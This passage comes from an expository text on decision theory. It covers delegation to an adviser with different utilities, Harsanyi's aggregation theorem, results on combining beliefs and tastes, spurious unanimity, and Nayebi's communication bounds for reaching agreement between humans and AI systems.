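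Whether delegating to the adviser is a good choice depends on how much its forecasts add and how often the two parties' utilities lead to different actions. Suppose a screening programme uses a test that only the adviser, with its threshold of 0.5, can read. The test gives 95 percent of patients a probability of 0.02 and the rest 0.6. Without the test, the doctor would wait with everyone, for an average utility of 0.951. If she delegates, the average rises to 0.971, the same as if she read the test herself.

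In a clinic where the adviser's forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, she would average 0.8 by treating everyone, or 0.82 if she could act on the forecasts herself. Delegating would lower her average to 0.775 because the adviser has a higher threshold for treatment.

### The box example

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with the box that holds −5, 3 or 8. Alice gets the contents if either she or Bob opens it. On her own, she would open it, because its expected value is 2. Bob knows more than she does, because he learns one value that is not in the box. But he also adds a constant to the value of opening it, and Alice knows only that this constant is equally likely to be +4 or −3.

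| Value Bob rules out | Average of the other two | Best for Alice | Bob with +4 | Bob with −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Open | Open | Open |
| 3 | 1.5 | Open | Open | Leave shut |
| 8 | −1 | Leave shut | Open | Leave shut |
| Alice's expected payoff | | 2.33 | 2 | 1.83 |

The three cases are equally likely, so a Bob with Alice's utilities would bring her (5.5 + 1.5 + 0)/3 = 2.33. The actual Bob brings her (2 + 1.83)/2 = 1.92, so she does slightly better by deciding alone. Deciding alone also comes out ahead in the paper's scores, but by too large a margin, because they use gains for Bob that total 32, while the paper's list of cases gives 43.

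If Bob reports his forecast and Alice decides, she expects the full 2.33. If he only recommends an action, she expects 2. He recommends leaving the box shut only if his constant is −3 and he has ruled out 3 or 8. The box is then still worth 0.25 to her on average, so she should open it whatever he recommends.

A constant anywhere between −1.5 and 1 would change none of Bob's choices, so Alice could delegate this box to a mildly biased Bob and lose nothing. She could not safely delegate every box to him, because some other box's value would be close enough to the point of indifference for his bias to change his choice.

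Delegation can also help when utilities differ more obviously. The box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225. On her own, Alice would leave it shut and get nothing. If Bob, who has square-root utilities, rules out one value and then decides for her, she expects about $22.90, although he sometimes opens the box when she would not. If he told her which value he had ruled out and let her decide, she would expect about $29.20.

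Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should delegate even if Bob charges $50. But at that price she expects to lose about $2, even if she pays him only when he opens the box, as they assume in their table.

An adviser may also have access to better options, which the paper calls greater reach. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and utilities, but she can reach three boxes and he can reach those three plus two better ones. If each faces one of their boxes at random, she expects 0.67 on her own and 1.9 through him, so she could pay him up to about 1.2 and still gain. Greater reach could also give a misaligned adviser more harmful options.

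### A compromise under a shared forecast

The doctor and the adviser could also choose as a group, using a utility function that combines both of theirs. John Harsanyi gave the classical argument for this in 1955. Suppose that the group and each of its members maximise expected utility using the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant.

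The condition on indifference means that the group's expected utility depends only on the members' expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two options gives each member, and the group, the average of their expected utilities for the two options. The group's expected utility must therefore be a linear function of the members' expected utilities, which makes it a weighted sum. The theorem does not require the weights to be positive or equal. To ensure that every weight is positive, the group must also prefer one option to another whenever at least one member does and no member prefers the reverse.

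In the running example, weighting the doctor and the adviser equally makes treating worth 0.65 to the group, halfway between its values for the two of them, so the group's threshold is 0.35. The group waits at a forecast of 0.3 and treats at 0.4.

If forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each party loses about 0.011 per patient under this rule, compared with always choosing the action. If one party always chose, the other would lose 0.045 per patient. The compromise therefore halves the total loss and splits it equally.

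Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 corresponds to some pair of weights, and the theorem does not determine which pair is fair. Multiplying the adviser's utilities by ten before adding them to the doctor's would raise the group's threshold to about 0.47. One way to set the scale is to make each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 before adding them, an approach that *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls relative utilitarian. The doctor's and the adviser's utilities already have this range, so this approach gives a threshold of 0.35.

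The rule also gives both parties a reason to exaggerate. If the adviser claimed a threshold of 0.8 and the doctor reported honestly, the average would be 0.5, the threshold the adviser wanted.

### When forecasts differ as well

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group's members agree on the probabilities. If they don't, averaging probabilities and utilities separately can produce a choice that every member opposes. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord*, gives an example adapted from Howard Raiffa's work on panels of experts. In medical terms, a patient has one of two strains of an infection, and the doctor and the adviser must choose between drugs X and Y. Their utilities are:

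| | X, strain 1 | X, strain 2 | Y, strain 1 | Y, strain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Adviser | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

The doctor puts the probability of strain 1 at 0.2, and the adviser puts it at 0.7.

| | Probability of strain 1 | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Adviser | 0.7 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Average of both | 0.45 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

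Both prefer Y, but a group that used their average probabilities and utilities would choose X. Even without averaging, both would prefer X if they discussed the evidence and agreed on a probability of 0.45 for strain 1. The doctor's expected utilities would then be 6.15 for X and 3.75 for Y, and the adviser's would be 5.85 and 5.15. No shared forecast would make both prefer Y, because the doctor prefers it only when the probability of strain 1 is below 0.25 and the adviser only when it is above 0.5.

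Other ways of combining the numbers do not remove the conflict. Several theorems show, under different assumptions, that a group with its own probabilities and utilities has little or no room for compromise if it must respect every unanimous preference of its members.

- Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered general rules that must work for any combination of opinions. Such a rule derives the group's probabilities only from the members' probabilities, and its utilities only from theirs. They showed that no rule of this kind can respect unanimity without making one member a dictator.
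- Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989) considered two particular people who have different probabilities and different utilities but rank at least one pair of results the same way. The only preferences that respect all their shared strict preferences, and that maximise expected utility, are those of one person or the other.
- Mongin (1995) allowed any number of people and used Savage's theory, with probabilities that can be divided as finely as one likes. If nobody's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', the group must take its utilities from one person. If nobody's utilities are such a combination, it must take its probabilities from one person.

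Extending Harsanyi's argument shows why. To respect unanimity, the group must rank options by a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own probabilities. With equal weights, the doctor's utilities under strain 1 count in proportion to 0.2 and the adviser's in proportion to 0.7. Under strain 2, the proportions are 0.8 and 0.3. The group would therefore value the same result, such as a week in hospital, mostly by the adviser's utilities under strain 1 and mostly by the doctor's under strain 2. No single utility function can value results in both ways unless the two people's utilities are equivalent or one of them has no weight.

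The argument assumes that a result is worth the same whichever outcome occurs. If the group's utilities can depend on the outcome, the weighted sum is a legitimate expected utility. But the group's probabilities then mean little, because the relabelling that prevents an observer from inferring a doctor's forecast from her choices also applies to the group.

If people agree on the forecast before choosing, the obstacle is removed, since Harsanyi's theorem then applies. Metschl notes that Harsanyi thought rational people could hold different beliefs only because they had different information, which they could exchange. Metschl replies that a decision often can't wait until they have done so.

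### Spurious unanimity

People sometimes agree on an action only because they disagree about both the probabilities and the utilities. Mongin (2016), in a paper he wrote in 1997, called this spurious unanimity. The case against requiring a group to respect unanimity rests on such examples, though the requirement seems minimal.

Suppose the doctor gains 1 from a bet if the patient is ill and loses 1 if the patient is well, while the adviser's gains and losses are the reverse. If the doctor's probability of illness is 0.9 and the adviser's is 0.1, each expects to gain 0.8, so both want the bet. If they share a probability p, the doctor expects 2p − 1 and the adviser expects 1 − 2p, so one wants the bet and the other does not, unless p is 0.5 and both are indifferent.

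If arranging the bet also took 0.1 utility from each of them, both would still want it at their original forecasts. Together they would be certain to lose 0.2, because the bet itself only moves utility from one to the other.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win, so both want to fight. But their expected utilities add up to −4 under any shared forecast, because one will win and the other will lose. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim that the gentlemen's agreement gives society no reason to favor the duel, but not that society should forbid it.

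Gilboa and colleagues require the group to respect unanimity only for options whose possible results are assigned the same probabilities by every member. If all members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utilities are a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities, with coefficients that add up to 1.

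A condition about agreed probabilities also determines how the group treats disputed ones. The proof starts with events to which every member gives a probability of one half. Each member is indifferent between betting on such an event and betting against it at the same stakes, so the group must be indifferent too, and it also gives the event a probability of one half. From this the proof derives the group's probability for every other event as a fixed combination of the members' probabilities. The coefficients can be zero or negative, so the theorem allows a dictator but does not require one.

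### Which agreements should count

The restricted condition does not cover many agreements that seem reasonable. If the doctor's forecast is 0.6 and the adviser's is 0.8, both want to treat, and each would still want to treat using the other's forecast. But because they disagree about the probability of illness, the condition does not require the group to respect their choice. Metschl describes this treatment of unanimity as radical and discusses a milder proposal by Isaac Levi. Levi would respect a shared preference if it is robust, meaning that each member would keep it under every other member's probabilities.

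Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a weaker condition in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. A unanimous preference counts if some single forecast, even one that nobody holds, would lead everyone to it. They argue that trade based on different tastes is acceptable because tastes can't be wrong, while trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken. Their condition therefore accepts the homeowner's insurance and rejects the bet.

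| Which unanimous preferences count | Bet at 0.9 and 0.1 | Treating at 0.45 and 0.55 | Treating at 0.6 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Those that some shared forecast would support | No | Yes | Yes |
| Those that survive swapping forecasts | No | No | Yes |
| Those based on identical probabilities | No | No | No |

In the middle case, the adviser would wait if it accepted the doctor's forecast of 0.45. Whether their agreement to treat is good grounds for a joint decision depends on where their forecasts would settle after discussion. Both would still want to treat if the forecasts settled above 0.5, but if they settled below it, the adviser would want to wait while the doctor still wanted to treat. If there is time, they should discuss their forecasts before voting.

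Agreement on an action can be misleading even when the probabilities are identical. *Bayesian social aggregation* discusses what Mongin and Pivato call complementary ignorance, where people agree on a probability only because each has different private information. In the clinic with two genetic markers, for example, two parties with the doctor's threshold would both want to treat every patient, so even the restricted condition counts their agreement. But if they pooled what they know, both would wait whenever the markers didn't match.

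Choosing an action is also harder when the parties share only a range of forecasts, such as 0.2 to 0.4, and decline to rank options when the ranking depends on which probability in the range is correct. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies such incomplete preferences. Its first theorem shows that a counterpart of the unanimity principle conflicts with respecting people's tastes even when everyone has the same set of priors.

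### Agreeing on the objectives too

Some of what looks like a difference in utility may be a difference in another forecast. Suppose the doctor expects 40 percent of treated patients to suffer side effects, the adviser expects all of them to, and both count side effects as a loss of 0.5. Their burdens of treatment are then 0.2 and 0.5, as in the running example. If they compared evidence and agreed on the rate of side effects, their thresholds would become equal. But if both accepted the 40 percent rate and the adviser counted side effects as a loss of 1.25, the adviser's burden would still be 0.5, and evidence about the rate would not make their thresholds equal.

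A doctor and an adviser may have several things to agree on. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models this kind of problem with M objectives and N parties, who may be people, AI systems or both. Each objective is a function that gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The parties agree if, for each objective and each pair of parties, their expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. They need not start with a common prior.

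The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), gives three lower bounds, omitting constant factors, on the number of bits the parties must exchange in the hardest cases. In the formulas, ν measures how far apart the parties' priors are and D is the number of possible states.

| Conversations covered | Bits needed in the hardest cases |
|---|---|
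| All | MN² · log(1/ε) |
| Those that leave the parties' beliefs closer together than their priors were, by a set factor | MN² · (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Those that first construct a common prior, with each bit changing the relative likelihood of two states by a limited factor | MN² · (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The first limit applies even to perfect Bayesians with unlimited computing power. It also applies when the parties share a prior, since the hard case in the 2025 proof gives everyone the same uniform prior. For ten objectives, a hundred parties and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 330,000 bits, or 42 kilobytes, which computers could exchange in an instant but a hundred people answering questions could not. It becomes prohibitive for computers too if the number of objectives grows exponentially, for example because nearly every state has its own objective.

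The second limit adds little to the first, because ν is at most 1 for these cases. The third can be far higher. For a doctor and an adviser with two objectives, thirty yes-or-no findings per patient and a prior distance of 0.1, it is more than 800 million bits. But this limit covers only parties who build a common prior in a particular way, and it assumes a special structure in what each party can initially tell apart. The calibrated protocols described earlier do not require a common prior.

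Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, using on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For ten objectives, a hundred parties and ε = δ = 0.1, the second term alone is 10²¹, far more than the general limit requires. For parties with limited computing power, the guaranteed running time grows exponentially with D. Even for two parties with one objective, a common prior and a tolerance of one half, the formula for imitating perfect Bayesians gives more steps than there are atoms in the universe.

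Nayebi argues that people should agree on a small set of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode all human values. He assumes honest parties, noiseless messages and common knowledge of what each party can tell apart, and argues that agreement would be harder without these assumptions. His recommendation is plausible for the hardest cases, but his lower bounds show only that such cases exist. Real objectives often overlap, and parties who can exploit the overlap may need to communicate much less.

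A more basic limitation is that the criterion compares the parties' expected scores on each objective, but not the weights they give to the objectives. The doctor and the adviser could agree exactly on the chances of illness and side effects and still weigh the two harms differently. Nayebi notes that an objective can instead be a function that marks the best action under a given utility function. The parties would then agree on which action is best by the doctor's utilities and which is best by the adviser's, but they would still have to decide whose utilities to use or how to weight them.
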